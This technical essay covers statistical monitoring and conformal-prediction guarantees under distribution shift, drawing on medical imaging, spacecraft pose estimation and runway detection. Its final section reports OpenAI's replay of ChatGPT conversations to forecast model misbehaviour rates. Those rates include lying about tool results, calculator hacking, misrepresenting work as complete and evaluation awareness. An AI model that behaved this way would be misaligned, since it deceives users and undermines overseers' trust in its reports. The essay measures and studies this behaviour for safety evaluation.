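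Later research tries to distinguish shifts that degrade a model's performance from those that don't. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor meant to raise an alarm only when performance deteriorates, and tests it on lymph node slides from different hospitals, among other data. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, apply the distinction to monitoring chest X-ray models. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for replacing informal checks with formal hypothesis tests. Koch and colleagues treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, and write that not every shift needs correcting.

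### How much difference a pass allows

A pass means that the test found too little evidence of a difference, which does not show that the difference is small. With 1,000 images in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit is 1.36 × √(2/1000), or 0.061, so two samples of nonconformity scores can differ by six percentage points and still pass. If that gap occurs at the conformal threshold, a model's coverage falls from 95% to 89% in use, which more than doubles its error rate. With 500 images in each sample and five grades, the limit is 0.10.

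For example, suppose the 5% of cases that used to score just below the threshold now score above it, doubling the error rate from 5% to 10%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 1,000 old and 1,000 new scores would detect this about a quarter of the time. If the team instead labels a random sample of new cases and counts how often the sets miss the right answer, it needs fewer than 200 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The count is more powerful because it measures only the change at the threshold, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has to allow for chance differences across the whole score distribution. For a failure like the kidney model's, ten labelled patients would almost always have been enough.

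A hospital that repeats a test every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. The software library MAPIE offers a method for continuous monitoring that works like a bet. Each new labelled case gets a score and a p-value, which is the share of scores so far that are at least as large as its own (MAPIE, *Exchangeability Tests*). If the cases are exchangeable, small p-values are no more common than large ones, so a gambler who bets on small ones does not gain on average. The monitor raises an alarm if the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times the original stake. For exchangeable cases, the chance of this is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

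MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing* warns that a test's failure to reject exchangeability "is not proof that the assumption holds" and that no single test can detect every violation. It also recommends keeping the data in their original order, because shuffling removes the evidence of change.

### Changes that unlabelled scans cannot reveal

As with the delivery robot's remounted camera, unlabelled images cannot reveal a change in the relation between image and correct answer, however many there are. Suppose 5% of scans are ambiguous and the prediction set for them contains only "healthy". At the hospital that supplied the calibration data, one in five of these patients has the disease, so these sets are wrong in 1% of all cases. A second hospital has the same mix of images, but its specialists follow a newer guideline that counts milder changes as disease. By that standard, four in five of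 the ambiguous patients have it, and the sets are wrong in 4% of all cases. Tests on the images or the model's outputs cannot detect this change, because both have the same distribution at the two hospitals.

Han and colleagues prove a general version of this. If nothing restricts how the new source differs from the original, two versions of the new source can need different thresholds yet look identical to a developer with unlimited labelled data from the original and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one. A rule that protects against both has to return larger sets than necessary in one of them. In the example, it would have to answer "healthy or diseased" for most ambiguous scans at both hospitals, which protects patients at the second but wastes specialists' time at the first.

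The result doesn't rule out label-free methods under a narrower assumption, such as that only disease frequency has changed. But the safety case must then include an argument for that assumption, and unlabelled data cannot establish it. Similarly, monitors meant to detect only harmful shifts may work well on the shifts researchers tried, but none can work on every shift.

### The cost of proving closeness

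An ordinary two-sample test assumes that the distributions are equal unless there is evidence against it. In an equivalence test, the team first sets a margin, the largest difference it could accept, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. It may claim that the distributions are close only if the data lead it to reject this assumption. A small or noisy sample therefore leads to no claim, whereas it would pass the ordinary test.

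The margin should follow from the safety case. Suppose the team wants to show that the error rate at a new hospital is at most one percentage point above the calibration rate. If both rates are actually 5%, the team needs about 5,900 labelled cases from the new hospital and as many from the calibration data for an 80% chance of showing this at the 5% significance level. If the calibration rate is known precisely, it needs only about 2,900 cases, all from the new hospital. A two-point margin requires a quarter as many cases.

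Showing that the full data distributions are close takes far more data. A tolerant test has to accept two distributions that differ by less than one stated distance and reject them if they differ by more than a second, larger one. A safety case needs a tolerant test because a strict test on enough data rejects even tiny differences, as with the collision avoidance data. Suppose each case falls into one of k categories. The number of cases needed to tell a known distribution from one that is far away grows with the square root of k. Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant showed around 2011 that a tolerant test needs a number that grows like k/log k. For the 192,000 combinations of the collision avoidance grid, ignoring constant factors, the first test needs about 440 cases and the tolerant test about 16,000.

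Photographs do not fall into a manageable number of categories, so any practical test first reduces each image to a short list of features. Two sets of images can be close in those features and still differ in ways the features leave out. In Koch and colleagues' result on sex, for example, a network that had not yet learnt the relevant feature detected no difference.

Nonconformity scores are easier to handle because they are single numbers, although computing them requires labels. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed cumulative curve of n independent scores can lie from the true one:

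P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.043 for 1,000 labelled cases from deployment. Even if the observed deployment curve matched the calibration curve exactly and the team knew the calibration curve perfectly, the gap D from the first section could still be as large as 0.043. A gap that large would reduce a 95% guarantee to 90.7%. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 18,400 labelled cases.

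### Spending the labels on recalibration

The same 1,000 labels support a stronger claim when used as calibration data. As the first section showed, a team with 999 scores can set the threshold at the 961st smallest and claim 95% coverage with 95% confidence. If the scores come from deployment, the claim applies to deployment without any comparison with the old data. The closeness argument gave 90.7% from almost the same number of labels.

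Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated on 1,000 patches from the two new clinics, and coverage returned to its target. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated on 1,000 labelled blood-cell images from an external data set. On another 1,000 images from that set, coverage was 90.2% for a 90% target and 94.6% for a 95% target. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce the 0.4-point shortfall.

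Both experiments drew their calibration and test images at random from one collection, as Luo and colleagues did with their shuffled driving data, so the results are weak evidence about future patients. The lymph node patches also come from only 50 slides across five clinics. Two clinics therefore supply about 20 slides, barely enough to set a 95% threshold if slides are the exchangeable units.

Coverage also varies more between calibration sets when the sets are small. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025), a tissue classifier with a 90% coverage target had less than 85% coverage for 19% of calibration sets of ten images. The Beta distribution from the first section predicts almost the same share, 20%, and less than 2% for sets of 200 images.

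Teams that also need reliable coverage within groups of patients have to divide their labels further. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of a small labelled sample from deployment to train a second model, which predicts where the original model will fail. The method calibrates on the rest of the sample and gives larger prediction sets to cases that look unreliable. The overall guarantee holds for any shift between the original data and deployment, because all the calibration cases come from deployment, but not for changes after the team has collected the sample.

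For a guarantee within each diagnosis, Han and colleagues give the minimum number of labels. With K diagnoses, a tolerated error of α and a tolerated chance δ that any threshold is too low, each diagnosis needs at least

ln(δ / 2K) / ln(1 − α)

cases. With five retinopathy grades, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, that is 51 cases per grade. Fewer than 1% of Koch and colleagues' photographs showed grade 3, so a specialist would have to label about 6,500 random photographs to find 51 of them. Choosing photographs that the model thinks are grade 3 would be quicker, but it would leave out the grade 3 cases that the model doesn't recognise.

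Hospitals make a mistake if they test a model using only the labels that routine care produces. Patients with suspicious scans have further examinations and get a firm diagnosis, while patients the model classified as healthy often go home without one. The labelled cases are therefore not exchangeable with all cases, and they include few of the diseases the model missed. To avoid this bias, a random sample of patients has to receive the full examination, which costs money and may require their consent.

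Pooling labels from many hospitals saves work but can hide local failures. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted deaths in intensive care from 106,488 records of 82 hospitals. They grouped patients by whether the hospital had recorded a certain measurement and gave each group its own threshold. On pooled patients, this reduced the average coverage error of the worst group for all three kinds of model. When they evaluated each hospital separately, the gains shrank, and for one kind of model the method made coverage worse. This is partly because errors in opposite directions cancel when hospitals are pooled. If the target is 90%, for example, coverage of 95% at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size averages to exactly the target.

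### What regulators ask for

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The Act doesn't mention calibration data, but its definition of validation data includes data used to tune parameters that the model doesn't learn in training, and a conformal threshold is such a parameter.

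Article 10 gives no number for "sufficiently", so a manufacturer has to choose a margin and defend it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Koch and colleagues note that Article 83 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor a device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime and to take corrective action where necessary. They propose that the manufacturer regularly test new images against the clinical validation data. If a test raised an alarm, the manufacturer would investigate the cause, update its analysis of benefits and risks, and document the outcome.

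The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its expectations mainly in guidance, which does not bind manufacturers. In 2021 it published ten principles with the Canadian and British regulators. Two of them are that study participants and data sets should represent the intended patient population, and that test data should be independent of training data. Draft guidance from January 2025 asks manufacturers to explain in their applications how their data represent this population. The FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, so that it does not need a new authorisation for each. Recalibration at each new hospital would suit such a plan.

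*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device problems, has no way to report a change in the patients a device is used on, because such a change is not an "adverse event". A hospital can report that a model harmed a patient, but not that its patients no longer resemble the validation data.

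## Spacecraft pose estimation calibrated on simulated images

A spacecraft sent to service or remove a satellite has to estimate the target's pose (its position and orientation) from its own camera images, since a dead satellite sends no information about itself. An undetected error in the pose can lead to an unsafe manoeuvre. Before launch, the team usually has no real images of the target to label, because no camera has photographed it up close in orbit.

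According to *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024), it is impractical to collect images in space with known poses. Teams therefore train their networks on computer-generated images, whose exact poses are known, and have little choice but to calibrate on such images too.

### The SPEED+ benchmark

SPEED+ is a public data set for measuring how much this substitution degrades performance. It contains 59,960 rendered images of Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission, and 9,531 photographs of a mock-up in a Stanford laboratory. *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes the mock-up as half scale. In the 6,740 Lightbox photographs, panels imitate diffuse light reflected by the Earth. In the 2,791 Sunlamp photographs, an arc lamp imitates direct sunlight, with glare and hard shadows. Tracking cameras and telemetry from the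 robots that hold the equipment give each pose to within millimetres and thousandths of a degree, according to *Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking* (2022), so faulty labels are a minor problem here.

Researchers call these photographs "real images", although they show a model in a laboratory. Labelled images from orbit are far rarer. Park and D'Amico use 25 from the PRISMA mission in *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022). A 95% threshold requires 19 independent images, but these 25 all come from one mission's rendezvous, so they count as one observation for a claim about other missions.

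Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, points out that the renderings and photographs have matching distributions of distance and pose, which a written ODD would list, and differ only in appearance. The renderer shades foil and metal with a formula chosen for speed, which does not reproduce the highlights and overexposure of real surfaces in harsh light. About 2.8% of the pixels in Sunlamp photographs are overexposed, against 0.07% in the renderings. Checking scenario coverage over distance and viewing angle would not reveal this gap, because the part of the support missing from the renderings concerns how metal looks under a lamp.

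The model that performs best on renderings may not perform best on photographs. In a 2019 competition on SPEED, the predecessor of SPEED+, the winner had an error score of 0.0094 on renderings and 0.3752 on photographs, about 40 times higher. The runner-up scored 0.0215 on renderings and 0.1140 on photographs, so its error on photographs was less than a third of the winner's.

### Calibrating on renderings

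Two studies from November 2026 calibrated on SPEED+ renderings and tested on the photographs. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, used an existing conformal method for poses:

1. A network trained on renderings looks for 11 fixed points on the satellite. For each point it outputs the most likely pixel and a probability p.
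2. For each calibration image, multiply each point's error in pixels by its p. The largest of the 11 products is the nonconformity score, so an image scores highest when the network is confidently wrong.
3. Take the threshold τ from the sorted scores, as in any split conformal method.
4. In a new image, draw a circle of radius τ/p around each predicted point. The prediction set contains every pose that puts all 11 points inside their circles.

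With τ = 2 pixels, a point with p = 0.5 gets a circle of 4 pixels and a point with p = 0.1 gets one of 20. Sometimes no pose fits all 11 circles, and the set is empty, which is a sign that the estimate should not be trusted. A failure is more dangerous when the set contains plausible poses but not the true one, because there is no such sign.

| Target coverage | Lightbox: covered | Lightbox: empty set | Lightbox: failed without warning | Sunlamp: covered | Sunlamp: empty set | Sunlamp: failed without warning |
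|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | – | – | 96.8% | – | – |
| 90% | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

Chenni and colleagues do not break down the failures at the 95% target.

The good result at 95% has little to do with whether the renderings resemble the photographs. The network apparently fails badly on at least 5% of the renderings, so the 95% threshold falls among the scores of these failures and is very large. The resulting circles are wide enough to contain almost any error. The 90% threshold falls among the scores of ordinary renderings and is too small for photographs. A team that tested only at 95% and then relaxed the target to 90% to get smaller circles would expect 10% of its sets to miss the true pose, but 34% would miss it on Sunlamp photographs.

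The other rows show how far apart the scores are. With the threshold set so that 80% of renderings score below it, only 10.6% of Sunlamp photographs do, so D, the largest gap between the two score curves, is at least 0.69. At the 95% target, the inequality from the first section would then guarantee at most 26% coverage, but the method reached 96.8%. The inequality holds but is loose here because it uses D, while coverage at one target depends only on the gap at one threshold.

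These failures can't be detected from a single image, but they can show up over a long series. An empty set can't contain the true pose, so with a 90% coverage target, at most 10% of sets should be empty if the calibration images are exchangeable with the new ones. On Sunlamp, 15.9% were empty, which an operator could have noticed without any labels. On Lightbox, 11.6% were empty, just over the limit, although coverage was nearly ten points too low. A share below the limit would therefore be only weak evidence of good coverage. Successive images of one approach also depend on each other, so the count would need a run-level correction like the one for robots.

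### Why another model did much worse

Dolgov used a simpler network, which outputs the pose directly from a small greyscale image. He used 1,000 renderings to calibrate a cone around the estimated orientation, with the target that it contain the true orientation 90% of the time. It did so for 89% to 91% of new renderings, but for only 21% to 38% of Lightbox photographs and 9% to 15% of Sunlamp photographs, depending on the training run and on whether the training images included artificial lighting changes.

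The difference from Chenni and colleagues is partly due to the accuracy of the networks. Dolgov's was wrong by 18 degrees on average on renderings and by 57 to 88 degrees on photographs, and he calls it a diagnostic baseline, not a flight-ready navigator. The 11-point method's typical error on photographs was under 3 degrees. The scores also differ. Dolgov's cone has the same width for every image, 26 to 33 degrees, whereas the circles around the 11 points widen when the network's confidence drops, which absorbs some of the shift.

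The choice of target coverage also exaggerates the contrast. At an 80% target, the 11-point method covered 31.2% and 10.6% of the two sets, which is close to Dolgov's result at a 90% target. Any figure for the loss of coverage between simulation and reality on SPEED+ therefore applies only to a particular model, score and target.

Among Dolgov's models, the least accurate ones lost the least coverage. With only 4,000 training images and a network with features learnt from everyday photographs, coverage was 85% to 87% on Lightbox and 83% to 85% on Sunlamp. But each cone contained about 80% of all possible orientations, so coverage on shifted data is only informative together with the size of the prediction sets.

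Coverage also depended on distance. For the position estimate, one of Dolgov's better models covered 58.4% of the nearest fifth of Sunlamp targets but only 0.1% of the farthest fifth, which were more than 8.3 metres away, because it placed distant targets much too close. A rendezvous starts at a distance, so its early images would have almost no coverage. Even on renderings, where overall coverage was about 90%, it fell from 92.9% for the nearest fifth to 80.9% for the farthest.

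Adapting the network to the new images did not restore coverage. Dolgov used unlabelled photographs from half of each set to update the averages by which the network scales its internal signals, and kept the cone width that had been calibrated on renderings. The average rotation error fell in every case, but coverage on the other half reached only 24% to 40% on Lightbox and 11% to 20% on Sunlamp.

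### Translating the calibration images

Chenni and colleagues changed the calibration images instead of the network. Their repair uses image translation, in which a network learns to redraw an image in the style of another collection:

1. Train a translation network on renderings and unlabelled photographs, separately for Lightbox and Sunlamp.
2. Redraw each labelled calibration rendering in the style of the photographs. Keep its pose label, because the translation should change light and texture but not the satellite's outline.
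3. Run the unchanged pose network on the redrawn images and compute the scores against the original labels.
4. Take the threshold from these scores and use it on the photographs.

Two translation networks, CycleGAN and DUNIT, gave nearly the same coverage. At the 90% target, coverage was 93.5% to 93.6% on Lightbox and 92.4% to 92.9% on Sunlamp. At most 3.3% of photographs failed without warning at any target from 70% to 90%, compared with up to 43.5% before.

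At the 95% target, CycleGAN fell slightly short, with coverage of 94.5% on Lightbox and 93.7% on Sunlamp, which is less than the untranslated renderings achieved. The circle sizes help to explain this reversal. In Chenni and colleagues' examples for the 90% target, the typical circle had a radius of about 11 pixels before translation and 86 to 111 pixels after. The radius on a given image is proportional to the threshold, so translation raised the 90% threshold eight- to tenfold. At 95%, the untranslated threshold covered more photographs than the translated one, so it must have been larger. It must therefore have grown at least eightfold between the two targets, which supports the explanation that it jumps to the scores of renderings on which the network fails. Perhaps the network is more often confidently wrong on clean renderings, whereas glare lowers its confidence and with it the score.

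Coverage after translation changed little with the target. On Lightbox, it fell from 94.5% to 92.1% when the target was lowered from 95% to 70%. Chenni and colleagues infer that most photographs have scores far below the thresholds, while a small group on which the network fails severely has scores above all of them. If so, coverage would probably fall further short of a 99% target than it did of the 95% target.

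The flat coverage also shows that the translated images are not exchangeable with the photographs. At the 70% target, 92.1% of Lightbox photographs scored within the threshold that covers 70% of translated images, so the two score curves still differ by at least 22 percentage points. The difference happened to raise coverage rather than lower it. However, the larger circles reduced accuracy, and at the 90% target the typical position error on Lightbox rose from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres. Chenni and colleagues therefore suggest a more moderate target, since a 70% target gave nearly the old accuracy with actual coverage of 92% and 88% on the two sets. A safety case that used the 70% target could claim a guarantee of 70% only if the images were exchangeable, and would have to base the remaining 18 to 22 points on the test photographs alone.

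Even the gap between translated images and photographs can be measured only because the mock-up photographs have labels. A team without labelled real images can't put a number on the gap in the inequality. Chenni and colleagues say this and describe their coverage as an empirical result, not a guarantee for other satellites, lighting or translation networks.

The test also favoured the method. The translators were trained on unlabelled photographs from the same set used for testing, apparently the very same photographs, so their training data already included the kind of glare in the test. Before a mission, the team might have only photographs of a mock-up, and any conditions missing from those would also be missing from the translated images. Training a translator during the approach would be difficult. Park and D'Amico require any method that adapts on board to work without the original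 training images, learn from images as they arrive, and need little computing. The method here, however, uses the renderings and a large collection of photographs.

The labels remain valid only if translation leaves the geometry unchanged. Chenni and colleagues support this assumption with example images in which the outline and antennas stay in place. If the translator shifted an antenna by a few pixels, the calibration scores would include an error that the pose network never made. This would usually enlarge the circles, which is the safe direction, but nothing guarantees it.

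### What the alternatives take for granted

The weighting that corrected the delivery robot's mix of weather also works for images if the team knows the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely an image is in use as in the calibration data. A classifier trained to tell renderings from photographs can estimate this ratio. If the training set has equal numbers of each, an image to which the classifier assigns probability c of being a photograph gets the weight c/(1 − c).

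This breaks down when the two kinds of image hardly overlap. Dolgov measured a total variation distance of 0.68 between the pixel brightness of renderings and of Lightbox photographs, and 0.83 for Sunlamp. The brightness of one random pixel is therefore enough to guess the kind of image with 84% accuracy for Lightbox and 91% for Sunlamp, and a classifier that sees the whole image would do much better. If it gives each of 1,000 calibration renderings a weight of 0.001 and a new photograph a weight of 999, the photograph holds 99.9% of the total weight. Its unknown score counts as infinite, like those of a new robot run, so the prediction set contains every pose. The weight estimate is also unstable, since raising c from 0.999 to 0.9999 multiplies the weight by ten.

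Robust conformal prediction instead assumes that the shift is no larger than a stated radius and raises the threshold accordingly. If the gap between the score curves is at most 0.05, a team that wants 90% coverage can calibrate at 95%. On SPEED+ this would have appeared to work, with 96.6% and 96.8% coverage. But the true gap was at least 0.59 on Lightbox and 0.69 on Sunlamp, more than ten times the assumed radius. A team that assumed the same radius and wanted 80% coverage would have calibrated at 85% and covered between 10.6% and 66.0% of Sunlamp photographs. With the correct radius, no finite threshold could guarantee 90% coverage. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) mentions other versions of the method. These use networks whose output can change only a little when the image changes a little, but hard shadows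 and glare are not small changes.

A small set of labelled real images can also correct a failure rate estimated on simulated images. The team photographs the target in n known poses, renders a matching image for each photograph, and counts failures in both sets. It then subtracts the failure rate on these renderings from the rate on the photographs, and adds the difference to the failure rate on a much larger set of renderings. SPEED+'s laboratory can produce such pairs, and *Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking* compares renderings and Lightbox photographs with identical poses and matching lighting.

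The number of photographs this saves depends on how often a photograph and its twin disagree. If the failure rates are r for photographs and s for renderings, and the pairs disagree in a share d of cases, the variance of one paired difference is

d − (r − s)²

compared with r(1 − r) for a photograph without a twin. On Sunlamp at the 90% target, r was 0.34 and s should be about 0.10, so d is at least 0.24 and the variance falls from 0.224 to 0.182 at best. Estimating the failure rate to within three percentage points would take about 780 labelled photographs instead of 960. If both rates were 10% and the pairs disagreed in only 2% of cases, it would take about 85 instead of 380. The method saves the most labels when the renderer is already good.

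The correction gives an unbiased estimate even if the renderer is poor, but it assumes that the labelled photographs are a random sample of the images the camera will take in use. Photographs of a mock-up meet this condition for the laboratory but not for orbit. The 25 PRISMA images were taken in orbit, but they came from one satellite on one mission, so they can't be treated as independent. If they were independent, they would almost be enough on their own, since the largest of 25 scores covers 90% of new images with 93% confidence.

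A method that adjusts its threshold after each mistake doesn't help either because, as Dolgov points out, a spacecraft in orbit gets no labels to show when its estimate was wrong.

### Runway images for landing aircraft

Aircraft makers face a milder version of the problem when they train a camera system to find the runway. Real images exist, but collecting them is expensive. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025), in *LARD*, published a data set of runway images made mostly with Google Earth Studio. Its training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways and 103 real ones of 38 runways, which people labelled by hand in frames from landing videos. (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, credit LARD with 1,800 real images, perhaps from a later release.)

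LARD has an unusually exact ODD for the aircraft's position. Ducoffe and colleagues define an approach cone with six ranges, including 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point and up to 4 degrees to either side of the centreline. The ODD also limits the task to clear daylight. The synthetic images sample the cone around its centre. The aircraft's position in the real frames is unknown, so they compare the time left to landing in those frames with the distance in the synthetic images. In the real frames, the runway tends to be towards the bottom right because of where the cameras were in the cockpits.

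Zouzou and colleagues trained two runway detectors on LARD's synthetic images and used conformal prediction to enlarge the detectors' bounding boxes so that a box contains the whole runway at least 70% of the time. They divided the allowed 30% error rate equally among the four sides of the box, which makes the boxes somewhat too large. Coverage on test images was 73.9% to 77.1%.

This result is little evidence of coverage on real images, since they make up only about 4% of the test set and Zouzou and colleagues give no separate figure for them. A method that covered 79% of the synthetic images and none of the real ones would score 75.5%, in the middle of the reported range. They used a fifth of the test set for the conformal results, so a random split would have left about 20 real images, too few for a separate estimate. Random splits also put images of the same runway on both sides of the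 split, since there are about 28 synthetic images of each runway. The SPEED+ results showed that meeting one coverage target is little evidence of meeting another, so 70% coverage is poor evidence for the much higher rate that a landing system would need.

Chigot and colleagues used simulated images only for training. They trained a runway detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and added 10,000 images from a flight simulator, half of them at night. On 200 real night images, the detector's average precision (a score out of 100 for finding runways and placing the boxes exactly) rose from 15.2 without the simulated images to about 43 with them. On 200 real daytime images, the best detector trained on such a mixture scored 67.5, against 58.6 for one trained on real images alone.

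The simulated night images were clearly useful for training, but they would be risky as calibration data. Calibration images have to produce errors of the same size as real ones, while training images only have to teach the detector something useful about night landings. Chigot and colleagues could measure the remaining drop of about 24 points between day and night only because they had real images of both. Those images came from eight airports that were not in the training data. If the airport is the unit of exchangeability, setting a 90% threshold for a new airport requires at least nine.

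An aircraft maker can at least photograph a ninth airport. The aircraft records its GPS position as it collects the images, and software derives the labels from that position, although poor calibration or a cloud in front of the runway can make the labels wrong. Chigot and colleagues add that flights outside normal conditions can be dangerous and are heavily regulated, so real images are scarcest in the conditions where a new threshold would matter most.

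## ChatGPT conversations replayed before a model release

Unlike aircraft makers, who have too few real images of the conditions they care about, a company that runs a chatbot has millions of real conversations. However, its users held them with the model it is about to replace. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how well such conversations predict the next model's behaviour. Their method, deployment simulation, estimates how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT, for example by writing forbidden sexual content or lying about what a tool returned.

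### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Let the candidate model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
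4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model label the new replies. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation.

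Using the same graders before and after the release makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 10 in 100,000 harmless replies and the true rate of misbehaviour is 2 in 100,000. The measured rate is 12 in both the replay and real use, so the forecast looks perfect. If the true rate triples to 6 with the next model, the measured rate rises only from 12 to 16.

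### Which conversations count

The study used about 1.3 million conversations, after software had removed account identifiers and other identifying information.

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
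| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

The replayed conversations all come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and only from the Thinking versions of these models. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats (which don't appear in the user's history), employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API through which other companies use the models, and the coding agent Codex. They also left out conversations with file attachments, because their software could not process them.

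In a safety case, this filter would be part of the ODD. The forecast rates describe only the use that remains after filtering, as Williams and colleagues say. The check after release applies the same filter, so it cannot show whether the model behaves differently in the excluded use. There are reasons to expect that it does. Someone who plans to ask for forbidden content has a motive to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing. API developers write their own instructions for the model, and an attached file can contain text from a stranger.

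If s is the share of all replies outside the slice, the overall rate is

(1 − s) × rate inside + s × rate outside

GPT-5.4's observed harassment rate inside the slice was 63.4 per 100,000 replies. If 40% of replies were outside it and harassment were three times as common there (both figures are invented), the overall rate would be 114 per 100,000. The stop-sign argument's assumption that the model always fails outside its scope is useless here because s is far too large. A safety case would need a separate forecast for each excluded kind of use.

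### The GPT-5.4 forecast

The main test was the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay GPT-5.2 conversations and later compared the resulting forecast with two weeks of real use. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed | Observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
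| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
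| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| Misrepresents work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.9 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (needless questions) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |
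| Claims background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

Some of these forecasts are very accurate. For example, the replay predicted almost exactly that lying about tools would triple. But all nine errors larger than a factor of 1.5 are underestimates, which are the dangerous kind of error for a safety case.

OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives about the same median error. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the table gives correlations of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, and most of the correlation arises because common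 kinds of misbehaviour stay common from one release to the next.

Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test of whether the replay beats the old rates. If a forecast is p and graders flag K of N replies after the release, its score is

−(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N

and a lower score is better. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the test did not support it. Two categories largely decide the average. The replay lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and leaving out either one would settle the comparison in favour of one side.

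The replay predicted the new rates better than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. This is encouraging because large changes matter most, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

A second test compared the replay with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing evaluation, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. To turn Challenging Prompts scores into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line with two free parameters for each category, using data from three earlier models. The replay did better than this rather fragile baseline in six of nine categories (p = 0.047).

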